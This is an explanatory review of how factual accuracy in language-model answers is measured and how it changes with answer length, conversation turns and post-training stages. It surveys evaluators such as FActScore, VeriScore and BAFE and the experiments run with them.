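# How factual accuracy declines in instruction-tuned language models, and what post-training does to it

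## What does it mean for an answer to be factually supported, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The models behind chat assistants are trained further to answer requests, and people use them to look up facts about medicine, history, companies and one another. Their longer answers usually mix true statements with false ones. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or fails to support it. An answer's factual precision is the percentage of its checkable statements that the evidence supports.

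Factual precision varies with the model, its training, and the subject, and it can fall as an answer grows longer or a conversation goes on. A model can raise its precision by getting more facts right, by stating fewer facts, or by declining to answer hard questions. Readers would value these very differently, so comparing models on precision takes some care.

### From base model to instruction-tuned model

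A base model has learned only to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Its parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests in conversation. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe has three training stages, which the institute also uses for OLMo 3, a later model family.

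In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests, pair each with a good response, and adjust the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. Lambert and colleagues used about 939,000 prompts for this stage. Volunteers wrote some of them, others came from real users' chats, and other models generated many of the rest. The examples convey manner as well as content. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that SFT shapes when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it presents its claims.

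Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a human or automatic judge has preferred one response. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The Tülu 3 team compared outputs from the SFT model and other models, and selected about 354,000 pairs. DPO itself does not check facts, and a judge may prefer a response because it is accurate or because it is fuller or better phrased.

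Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a model write answers and rewards those that a program can confirm are correct. It therefore needs tasks with a definite test, such as whether a sum is right or whether a response has exactly three paragraphs, as instructed. Lambert and colleagues used mathematics and instructions of this kind. A biography has no comparably simple test, so RLVR in this form does not directly reward accuracy in long factual answers.

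Developers differ in how much they release. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and recipe. An open-weight model comes with only its weights, so anyone can run it but outsiders cannot see what it learned from. A proprietary model comes with none of these, and outsiders can only send it requests. The less developers release, the less researchers can find out. Becker and colleagues could test OLMo 3 after each stage of post-training because its developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from each one. For Qwen 3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, they had neither the checkpoint after SFT nor the data, so they could not trace its accuracy to a particular stage. Some models fall between these categories. Tülu 3's post-training is fully open, but it starts from Llama 3.1, a base model whose training data Meta has not released.

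### Checking an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks biographies one "atomic fact" at a time, meaning a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, because whole biographies and even ordinary sentences are too coarse to mark true or false. In ChatGPT's biographies, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Other papers use "atomic claim" or "subclaim" for much the same thing, and this section uses "claim".

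Min and colleagues also chose to check whether a named source, in their case Wikipedia, supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true in some absolute sense. Most later work has kept this choice. It makes the task manageable, but it assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but Min and colleagues accept that debatable or nuanced subjects do not.

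Checking usually takes four steps. Suppose a model has written a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions the film *The Devil's Advocate* and its director.

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model reads the text sentence by sentence and lists what each sentence asserts. One item on the list might be "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford".
2. Make each claim self-contained. Nobody can check that sentence without knowing which film it means, so the evaluator replaces "the film" with the title. Some evaluators skip this step.
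3. Retrieve evidence. The evaluator searches Wikipedia or the web for passages that bear on the claim.
4. Judge support. A language model receives the passages and the claim and decides whether the passages support it. In FActScore the prompt consists of the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?".

Splitting helps most where sentences are dense. *CREDENCE* (2026) tests an automatic fact-checker on five benchmarks, with and without splitting, and reports a gain of 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple and 25.8 points on complex scientific assertions. Modern language models also seem to split text reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misreported the original answer. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without their context.

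### How the main evaluators differ

FActScore follows the simplest form of this outline. It extracts every claim in the answer, leaves pronouns unchanged, and looks for evidence in Wikipedia, usually on the page about the person in question. Relying on that page can cause errors. For example, Flaherty's page does not say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore marks a correct claim about the director as unsupported, even though the film's own page confirms it.

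SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites each claim to stand alone and discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question. By default it searches five times per claim, which makes it slow.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticises FActScore and SAFE for extracting every claim, including those that no evidence could settle. SAFE had extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number" as claims to verify. It had also split one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so one fact counted four times. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so the claims are self-contained when first extracted. Three people who compared its claims with SAFE's preferred VeriScore's 93% of the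 time.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents BAFE, which first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If a claim fails, BAFE rewrites it to stand alone and checks it with a single Google search.

*ElementCheck* (2026) relies less on full splitting, on the grounds that different ways of splitting make the results unstable. *EAVer* (2026) trains one agent to group related claims, search only where it is unsure, and reuse evidence. The older designs are still in everyday use, often with newer models. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

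### What the standard prompt sets ask

Most results in this field come from a few sets of prompts, and scores vary a good deal depending on which set is used.

Each prompt in the Biography set is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Min and colleagues had humans check biographies of 183 people and checked those of another 500 automatically. Everyone in both groups has a Wikipedia page. The set is hard because it includes obscure people as well as famous ones. ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure.

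*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses some 7,900 names of people, places, products and other things taken from real chatbot conversations. Each name goes into the prompt "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" About 52% of the entities have no Wikipedia page, so the evidence comes from web pages gathered in advance through Google. People are the difficult category here too. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 58.9% on people and 86.0% on computing.

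LongFact is a set of GPT-4-generated prompts on 38 topics that ask for long accounts of specific objects or concepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked the model to tell them about 140 of its concepts, such as the Hendra virus. LongFact is much easier than Biography. On VeriScore's 100-point scale, the small model Gemma-2B-it scored 60.7 on LongFact and 4.6 on Biography, while GPT-4o scored 86.7 and 56.7. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt set was used.

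### From verdicts to a score

For one answer $y$, let $n(y)$ be the number of claims and $s(y)$ the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

$$P(y) = \frac{s(y)}{n(y)}.$$

FActScore averages this over the prompts that the model answers. If $X$ is the full set of prompts, $A$ the subset that the model answers, and $y_x$ the answer to prompt $x$, then

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} P(y_x).$$

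The score excludes refusals, meaning responses in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Min and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't penalize a model that refuses often or says little, so they recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score. In their results, for example, Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, had nearly the same precision at the same size, but Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version made about 46 claims per answer and Alpaca's about 17.

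Some studies use a variant under the same name that counts every refusal as a fully supported answer:

$$\text{FActScore}_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\left(\sum_{x \in A} P(y_x) + |X| - |A|\right).$$

Becker and colleagues report a version of FActScore that credits refusals, together with "%Supp.", the percentage of supported claims across all non-refused answers. The two can differ widely. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Instruct refused 243 of 500 biography prompts, and its FActScore with refusals credited was 79.3, while its %Supp. was 60.5.

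A third approach brings in coverage, which is how many supported claims, or how many of the facts that matter, an answer contains. The usual formula is F1@K, which came from SAFE and which VeriScore adopted. It sets a target of $K$ supported claims and defines recall as

$$R_K(y) = \min\left(\frac{s(y)}{K},\, 1\right),$$

then combines recall with precision in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low:

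$$F_1@K(y) = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y) + R_K(y)}.$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero, and so does a refusal. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, $K$ depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a model that gives long answers can change the other models' scores.

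An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three models receive the same ten prompts. Model A answers all ten at length, Model B answers all ten briefly, and Model C answers six and refuses four. Each model's answers all contain the same number of claims, and $K$ is the median number of claims across all the answers, which is 20.

| Model | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Supported per answer | FActScore | FActScore, refusals credited | F1@K |
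|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 32 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| C | 6 | 20 | 17 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 51.0 |

Each model ranks first on one of the measures. Model A's answers contain 320 supported claims and 80 unsupported ones, while Model B's contain 90 and 10. The measures also differ in whether they score a poor answer above a refusal. If Model C had answered the four prompts it refused, with 10 of 20 claims supported in each answer, its score with refusals credited would have dropped from 91 to 71, while its F1@K would have risen from 51 to 71.

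Rankings of real models also change with the measure. On WildHallucinations, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest factual precision of 15 models at 93.4%, but it answered only 73% of the prompts. GPT-4o reached 92.3% and answered 95%. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues also computed a strict score, which gives a point only when the model answers and every claim in the answer is correct. On this score, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led by about six points. GPT-3.5 ranked fifth on precision, but its answers contained the fewest claims of any model, which probably helped its strict score because fewer claims mean fewer chances for an error.

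F1@K tends to favor longer answers. A later version of GPT-3.5 scored 12.5 points below an earlier one on VeriScore's average, and Song and colleagues attribute this to its answers being about half as long. They doubt that longer answers should always score higher, particularly because later facts in long answers tend to be less accurate.

All of these scores count claims without weighing their importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. An answer that says "nine" and then correctly describes the planets at length still scores high on precision. Wanner and colleagues took answers to 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important piece of information in each. FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7%. When they deleted that piece instead,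 the score barely changed. An alternative is to list in advance the facts a good answer needs, known as "nuggets", and check how many appear. This measures coverage more directly than F1@K, which counts any supported claim towards its total, however trivial, but it requires someone to prepare a list for every question.

### How far automatic judges agree with people

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested three of the evaluators on 786 claims from generated biographies. Three people with full internet access checked every claim, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

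| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

These figures come from BAFE's own developers and cover only biographies, where claims are short and concrete. FActScore's low result also reflects a different standard for correctness, because its judge could use only Wikipedia while the human checkers could use any source.

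An automatic evaluator can misjudge many individual claims and still estimate a model's overall score accurately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller LLaMA model combined with a second statistical check, but most of ChatGPT's errors were unsupported claims marked as supported, which inflated the overall scores. The LLaMA combination came within 1.4 points of the human score for one model and 0.4 for another, but was off by 9.9 points for a third, the search-assisted PerplexityAI. An evaluator that has done well on some models therefore still needs to be checked on new ones.

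Changing the judge can shift every model's score. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt FActScore from openly available models and compared it with the two original versions. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1, 59.9 or 50.1 depending on the version. The order of the ten models they tested hardly changed, and the correlation with both original versions was above 0.99. Rankings from one pipeline are therefore fairly trustworthy where the gaps are wide, but absolute scores from different papers are not comparable. Narrow gaps deserve caution, such as those on WildHallucinations, where the top four models are within two points of one another.

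The largest remaining problem is insufficient evidence. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted fewer than 3%. The other 42% were inconclusive, usually because some part of the claim didn't appear in the results. One inconclusive claim, which may well be true, was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, while Becker and colleagues leave out claims that their judge labels "Not known". For the 320 claims, counting the inconclusive ones as unsupported gives a factual precision of 55%, and leaving them out gives 95%. This 40-point gap comes entirely from how inconclusive claims are counted, and it is larger than almost any difference between models.

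Other errors enter earlier in the process. If an evaluator does not rewrite claims to resolve ambiguous references, a search for "the film" may return the wrong one. Unverifiable claims, such as opinions and comparisons, lower a model's score even though no evidence could refute them. When a claim still contains several assertions after splitting, the judge may accept the whole claim on evidence for only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this repeatedly among its misjudged claims, and also found that web evidence from the wrong date causes errors on time-sensitive claims. Human labels can be wrong too. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that their annotators had marked as unsupported, and found that three were mislabeled.

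### Support from the world and support from a document

Factual support is easily confused with faithfulness, which is whether an answer agrees with a document given to the model. Suppose a model summarises a two-year-old report that names a chief executive who has since left. A summary that repeats the name as the current chief executive is faithful to the report but false. If the model instead uses the successor's name from its own parametric knowledge, the summary is true but unfaithful. Papers use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, so a hallucination rate for summaries cannot be compared directly with one for biographies. Checking claims against the sources a model cites falls somewhere between measuring factual support and measuring faithfulness.

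The two tasks share their final step, in which a judge decides whether a given text supports a given claim, and research on faithfulness has examined that step closely. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-tested five automatic judges on 14 datasets of human-labelled claims, drawn from 11 collections. The two best judges had almost the same overall accuracy, about 77% and 76%. Yet on five of the datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either judge flagged as unsupported were flagged by both. When used to compare systems, the two judges were wrong in 20% and 26% of comparisons, either because they found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or because they missed one that the labels did show, though they never reversed the direction of a real difference.

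Some of the errors arose because the judges relied heavily on wording shared between the claim and the document. They tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from it. An evaluator that ends in the same kind of judgement may well have the same weakness, and would then give too much credit to a model that invents one detail inside an otherwise familiar sentence.

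## Does an answer become less accurate as it gets longer, and why?

In a long answer, early claims are usually more likely to be supported by evidence than later ones. Both human checkers and automatic evaluators have found this, mostly in biographies. In the best-controlled experiment, the share of supported claims was only four percentage points lower in 500-word biographies than in 100-word ones, and most of the drop seems to come in the first few sentences. A few studies find no drop towards the end of an answer.

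Researchers have measured the effect by having a model answer the same question at several lengths and comparing the accuracy scores, or by comparing early and late claims within one answer. The two methods can give different results, because a model asked for 500 words may also write its opening differently than it would in a shorter answer.

### Early observations of the decline

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that precision was clearly lower in the later parts of the biographies that people had checked by hand for FActScore. This held for all three systems: InstructGPT (an older OpenAI model), ChatGPT and the search-assisted PerplexityAI. The researchers suggested two explanations but tested neither. Biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and an early error may lead to later ones.

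Their labels contain some evidence that errors do lead to more errors. The annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant instead of unsupported. In the biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, they mostly did so because the claim depended on an earlier false one. For example, if a biography wrongly puts an actor in a film, a claim about that film's director is irrelevant to the actor. For each model, about a quarter of the claims that failed the check were marked irrelevant.

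Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, analysed the same hand-checked biographies sentence by sentence, then did the same for six newer models using FActScore instead of human checkers. They grouped sentences by relative position, so the third sentence of six counts as halfway through. Precision was generally highest at the beginning and lower afterwards, though it barely changed in two of the six models, Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral Large. Supplying retrieved documents raised overall precision but did not remove the decline.

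These comparisons cannot separate the effect of where a fact appears from the effect of what the fact is. A biography almost always begins with who the person is and when they were born, and a model may find these facts easy to get right wherever they appear. To test whether length itself matters, an experimenter has to vary the requested length and keep the rest of the request the same.

### The same request at five lengths

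Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies and for descriptions of LongFact concepts, telling it to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They checked the claims with their evaluator, BAFE. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the LongFact concepts it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

Each of these scores is an average over whole answers, so it understates how much less reliable the additional text is. A rough estimate is possible if the answers are about as long as requested, contain the same number of claims per word at every length, and open as accurately as a shorter answer would. If $P_a$ is the precision of answers of $a$ words, the precision of the text between word $a$ and word $b$ is then

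$$P_{a \to b} = \frac{b\,P_b - a\,P_a}{b - a}.$$

| Part of the answer | Biographies | LongFact concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1 to 100 (measured) | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| Words 101 to 200 (estimated) | 89.9% | |
| Words 201 to 500 (estimated) | 89.4% | |
| Words 101 to 500 (estimated) | 89.5% | 96.6% |

By these estimates, the error rate nearly doubles after the first 100 words, from 5.5% to 10.5% in biographies and from 1.9% to 3.4% on LongFact. In biographies it then hardly changes: the difference between the second 100 words and the remaining 300 is half a percentage point, which is too small to mean much. A 500-word biography would contain almost five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and eight to nine times as many unsupported ones.

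The assumption about openings is the weakest, because the model does not write a long answer by adding to a short one. Sentence-level figures from another of their experiments don't depend on that assumption and support the same conclusion. In GPT-4o's biographies, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across everything after the first. The second sentence is about five points below the first, but the average for everything after the first is only about one point lower than the second. So the opening of a GPT-4o biography seems to be easy to get right, and precision is fairly level after it.

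### Several questions in one request

Accuracy falls much more steeply when a request contains several distinct questions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used 600 requests built from Wikipedia articles, half from widely read pages and half from obscure ones. Each request asks for five facts, and the models also received the same five questions one at a time. Across 16 open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position.

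"Position" here means a question's place in the request, and accuracy means the share of requested facts that the model got right. Omitted facts presumably count as errors, so the score is closer to coverage than to precision.

A more serious problem is that the later questions may be harder. An OpenAI model wrote the five questions for each topic from the article, and a natural first question is about the basics. Most of the tested models scored between 30% and 50% when they received the questions one at a time, below the 51.3% for first facts in the long requests, which suggests that the first questions were easier than average. Comparing the fifth question in a request with the same question asked alone would isolate the effect of position. Combining the questions does seem to reduce accuracy somewhat, because almost all the models did better when they received them separately.

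### Does one error lead to others?

If errors spread through an answer, an unsupported claim should make the next claims more likely to be unsupported too. Zhao and colleagues turned each GPT-4o biography into a series of zeros and ones, with a one for each unsupported claim. They then computed how strongly each value correlates with the value $k$ claims later:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}.$$

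Here $N$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $d_t$ is the value for claim $t$ minus the answer's unsupported share. The average coefficient was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave almost the same result. The coefficient for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was 0.18 for neighbouring claims and close to zero beyond that.

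If about 9% of claims are unsupported overall, a coefficient of 0.1 implies a rate of about 18% immediately after an unsupported claim, twice the overall rate. But this link disappears after one claim, so it cannot produce a decline that continues through the answer. Some of the link may not be due to one error leading to another, since neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, where a single mistake can make both false.

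Zhao and colleagues also made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the altered version. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Precision in the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the second fell by only half a point. Across everything after the first sentence, precision was slightly higher with the altered version (91.2%) than with the original (90.8%). A wrong date of birth is a mild test, though, because few later facts in a biography follow from it.

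Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, studied errors that later claims do depend on. They put 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, to three instruction-tuned models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. They kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of failing claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The new continuations were about as long as the originals, so shorter text does not explain the drop.

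Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well as inserting the correct one. The continuation was free of errors in 60.8% of answers with the new wrong fact and 54.6% with the correct one, a difference well within chance. When asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. It is therefore hard to argue that, for these questions, an early error stopped the models from giving facts they would otherwise have got right.

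Selection probably explains some of the improvement. The 111 answers were chosen because each contained a wrong fact with more claims built on it, and nearly all of them had further errors. Almost any change that makes the model write a new continuation would tend to improve such answers. Sadi and colleagues suggest something similar, that some later errors were made up independently of the first and that a new opening happens to produce fewer of them. They also suggest that any substitution breaks a chain of elaboration that the original error had supported, but their design cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They note that earlier experiments on "snowballing", in which models supported a wrong answer with claims they labelled false when asked separately, used facts that the models had learned. Errors may propagate more strongly in such cases.

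The 16 open-weight models also produced runs of correct and incorrect claims. In tests by ul Islam and colleagues, accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct claims in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as correct claims making further correct claims more likely, and errors making further errors more likely. However, their requests mix famous topics with obscure ones, and a model that has just got four claims right probably knows the topic well. The correlation test on GPT-4o largely avoids this problem because it compares each claim with the average for its own answer, and the link is weak in that test.

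### Does the amount of preceding text matter?

A model has to take more text into account with every word it adds, and this alone might lower its accuracy. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They scored only the career section.

Adding a few hundred words of preceding text made no meaningful difference to GPT-4o's precision in the career section. When the early life section came first, precision was 92.50% after about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. When the personal life section came first, it was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450. The experiment did not test reports of thousands of words, or conversations, where much of the preceding text comes from someone else.

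### Does the model run out of reliable facts?

Zhao and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion. A model can fill a short answer with what it knows best, but in a long answer it has to add details it knows less well, and some of these will be guesses.

They tested this by comparing answers about one topic with answers of the same length split between two. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote two answers that each gave 200 words to early life and 200 to career, once in each order. Both conditions therefore produced 400-word answers and the same total number of words on each topic, but the single-topic condition made the model go further into a topic at one time.

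Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher in the two-topic condition for every pair of topics. For early life and career, it was 88.3% compared with 86.0%, and for early life and personal life, 85.4% compared with 82.5%. The two 200-word sections on a topic probably repeat many of the same facts, so in effect the experiment compares the first 200 words on a topic with the first 400.

This is good evidence that precision depends on how deeply an answer goes into a topic, even when its total length stays the same. It does not show that GPT-4o had run out of reliable facts, because the experiment did not measure which facts the model had learned. Errors that spread within a topic and stop when the topic changes would produce the same gap, although the weak correlation between neighbouring claims makes this unlikely to explain much of it.

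The model may also state true facts that the evidence doesn't cover. BAFE's sources are more likely to confirm where an actor was born than which school play they appeared in, so true but minor details could lower the score just as invented ones do. People could find out how much of the gap this explains by thoroughly researching a sample of claims from late in the answers.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples also fits their explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word biography dated his term there from February 2010. The error concerns something the shorter answer also covered, so it looks more like inconsistent recall than a lack of facts.

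The choice of topic also affects these scores more than length does. Precision was 85.4% when GPT-4o wrote 200 words each on early life and personal life, but 90.5% in 500-word biographies with no set topic. When free to choose, the model seems to include facts that it is more likely to get right, or that the sources are more likely to confirm.

Tu and colleagues come closer to measuring what a model knows. They turned each of ChatGPT's claims into a question and an answer, then asked ChatGPT whether the answer was correct. When they added the option "None of the above", ChatGPT stopped endorsing many supported claims, and this happened more often with claims from later in the biography. So ChatGPT seems less sure of its later claims even when they are true, as the exhaustion explanation predicts. Some later claims may also have produced vaguer questions, which would have the same effect.

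They also derive a formula that links these judgements to precision. Let $K$ be the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, $U$ the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect, and $\sigma$ its factual precision. If the model endorses the same share of its claims as the evidence supports, then

$$\sigma = K\sigma + (1-U)(1-\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma = \frac{1-U}{2-U-K}.$$

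For ChatGPT, this formula closely reproduces the decline that human checkers found, but the match depends mostly on the assumption behind the formula. The formula implies that precision falls as a model gets better at spotting its own errors, and for a model that judges every claim correctly, it becomes zero divided by zero. In the newer models, $K$ and $U$ change little from the start of an answer to the end, so they don't explain much of the decline in those models.

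A similar pattern appears when models describe pictures, where they do not need to recall facts. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5 wrote 1,500 image captions. Among claims that mentioned an object, the share naming one that was not in the image rose from 6.7% for the first claim to 10.5% for the second, 13.6% for the third and 19.9% from the fourth onwards. The most obvious objects probably come first in a caption, much as the best-known facts come first in a biography. But the cause may be different, because earlier studies report that such models rely less on the image as they write.

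### Studies that find little or no decline

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) examined claim position in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, a study of ways to check claims without outside evidence. They grouped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to the WildHallucinations prompts by number of claims and plotted the share of unsupported claims by relative position. They saw no systematic rise in that share towards the end of the answers. Their plots cover answers with up to 12 claims, whereas the GPT-4o biographies in the planted-error test had about 60.

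Wanner and colleagues plotted the cumulative precision of GPT-4o's one-paragraph answers, so each point averages all claims up to that position. Precision stayed high throughout, apart from a slight dip after the first claim. They attribute the dip to openings that state something obvious, such as "X is a song". But a cumulative average understates later changes. If 90% of the first ten claims are supported and 80% of the next ten, the average falls only to 85%.

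These findings conflict less with the GPT-4o experiment than they first appear to. GPT-4o's precision fell mainly between the first and second sentences and then stayed fairly level, so a study of the later parts of an answer would find little decline. The prompts also differ, since WildHallucinations asks for a paragraph and lets the model stop at any point, while an instruction to write 500 words forces it to continue. The clearest declines come from biographies, which open with unusually easy facts, and the decline on LongFact concepts was only 1.2 points.

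Data preparation could have hidden a decline as well. Vazhentsev and colleagues removed about 21% of the claims because they were vague or made no sense without their context, such as "He rose to international fame". Pronouns are more common after the opening sentence, so this filter may have removed more late claims than early ones. Using relative position could also have hidden a decline, because it groups the second claim of a four-claim answer with the sixth claim of a twelve-claim answer. But relative position cannot be the whole explanation, because Tu and colleagues used it too and still found a decline in most models.

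The decline may depend on the model, as the flat results for Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral Large suggest. Zhao and colleagues ran the five-length experiment and the tests of planted errors, preceding text and exhaustion only on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They repeated only the correlation test on other models, and they suggest studying open models in future work. Running the five-length experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or one of the Mistral models would show whether the decline depends on the model or on how each study measured it.

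### More errors at the same rate

Longer answers contain more errors even when precision does not fall. At 90% precision, an answer with 20 claims contains two unsupported ones on average, and an answer with 60 contains six. If errors were independent, the chance of an answer having none would drop from about 12% with 20 claims to 0.2% with 60. Tu and colleagues found that the number of unsupported claims rose considerably from the beginning to the end of the two Mistral models' answers, although precision was nearly constant. This can happen when later parts of an answer contain more claims, both supported and unsupported.

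Fiction shows a comparable pattern. *Lost in Stories* (2026) finds that the number of times a generated story contradicts itself grows roughly in proportion to its length. That implies a steady error rate, although these errors are inconsistencies within the story, not false statements about the world.

Length is a poor guide to accuracy across different models. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares systems that answer legal questions using retrieved documents. The systems built on GPT models wrote longer answers than those built on open-weight models but had lower hallucination rates. Within a single model, however, a change in length can change precision while the model's knowledge stays the same, so a training stage that makes answers longer can lower the model's score.

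## How much does accuracy change from one turn of a conversation to the next?

Models usually answer follow-up questions less accurately than the first question in a conversation. On real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 to 59 out of 100 between the first question and the third, then stayed roughly level. But follow-ups are different questions, and often harder, so these drops do not show how much the conversation itself lowers accuracy. In coding conversations, where follow-ups tend to get narrower, errors become less common.

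A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. From the second turn on, the model's input includes all the earlier messages and its own replies. In the GPT-4o experiment on preceding text, a few hundred words written earlier made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but the model had to write the same career section every time. In the conversation studies described here, the question changes from turn to turn.

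### Three turns with required citations

For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier test of legal research tools. The research questions are based on abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them rarely cited and half with more than 1,000 citations. The medical questions are based on guidelines that were public before 2023. A typical coding question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

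After the tested model replies, a second model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. In law, research and medicine, every question also includes an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual statements.

An automatic judge then extracts claims together with their citations. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, opens web pages and PDFs, and compares the claim with the most relevant passages. A claim fails if the cited work does not exist, if its details are wrong, or if it does not fully support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper stresses that the benchmark's answers should not change over time. The hallucination rate is the percentage of checked claims that fail.

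This is a stricter standard than factual precision, because a true claim fails if the model attaches it to the wrong source, so none of the figures below is the share of statements that are false. The judge rejected one citation because it gave the last page of an article as 644 instead of 645. Claude Opus 4.5, answering research questions without web search, had a hallucination rate of 84.0%. The reference itself failed for 38.6% of its claims, so about 45% of its claims cited a real work that did not fully support them. With web search, the overall rate fell to 29.6%.

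Fan and colleagues checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. Its verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which reads only search snippets. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

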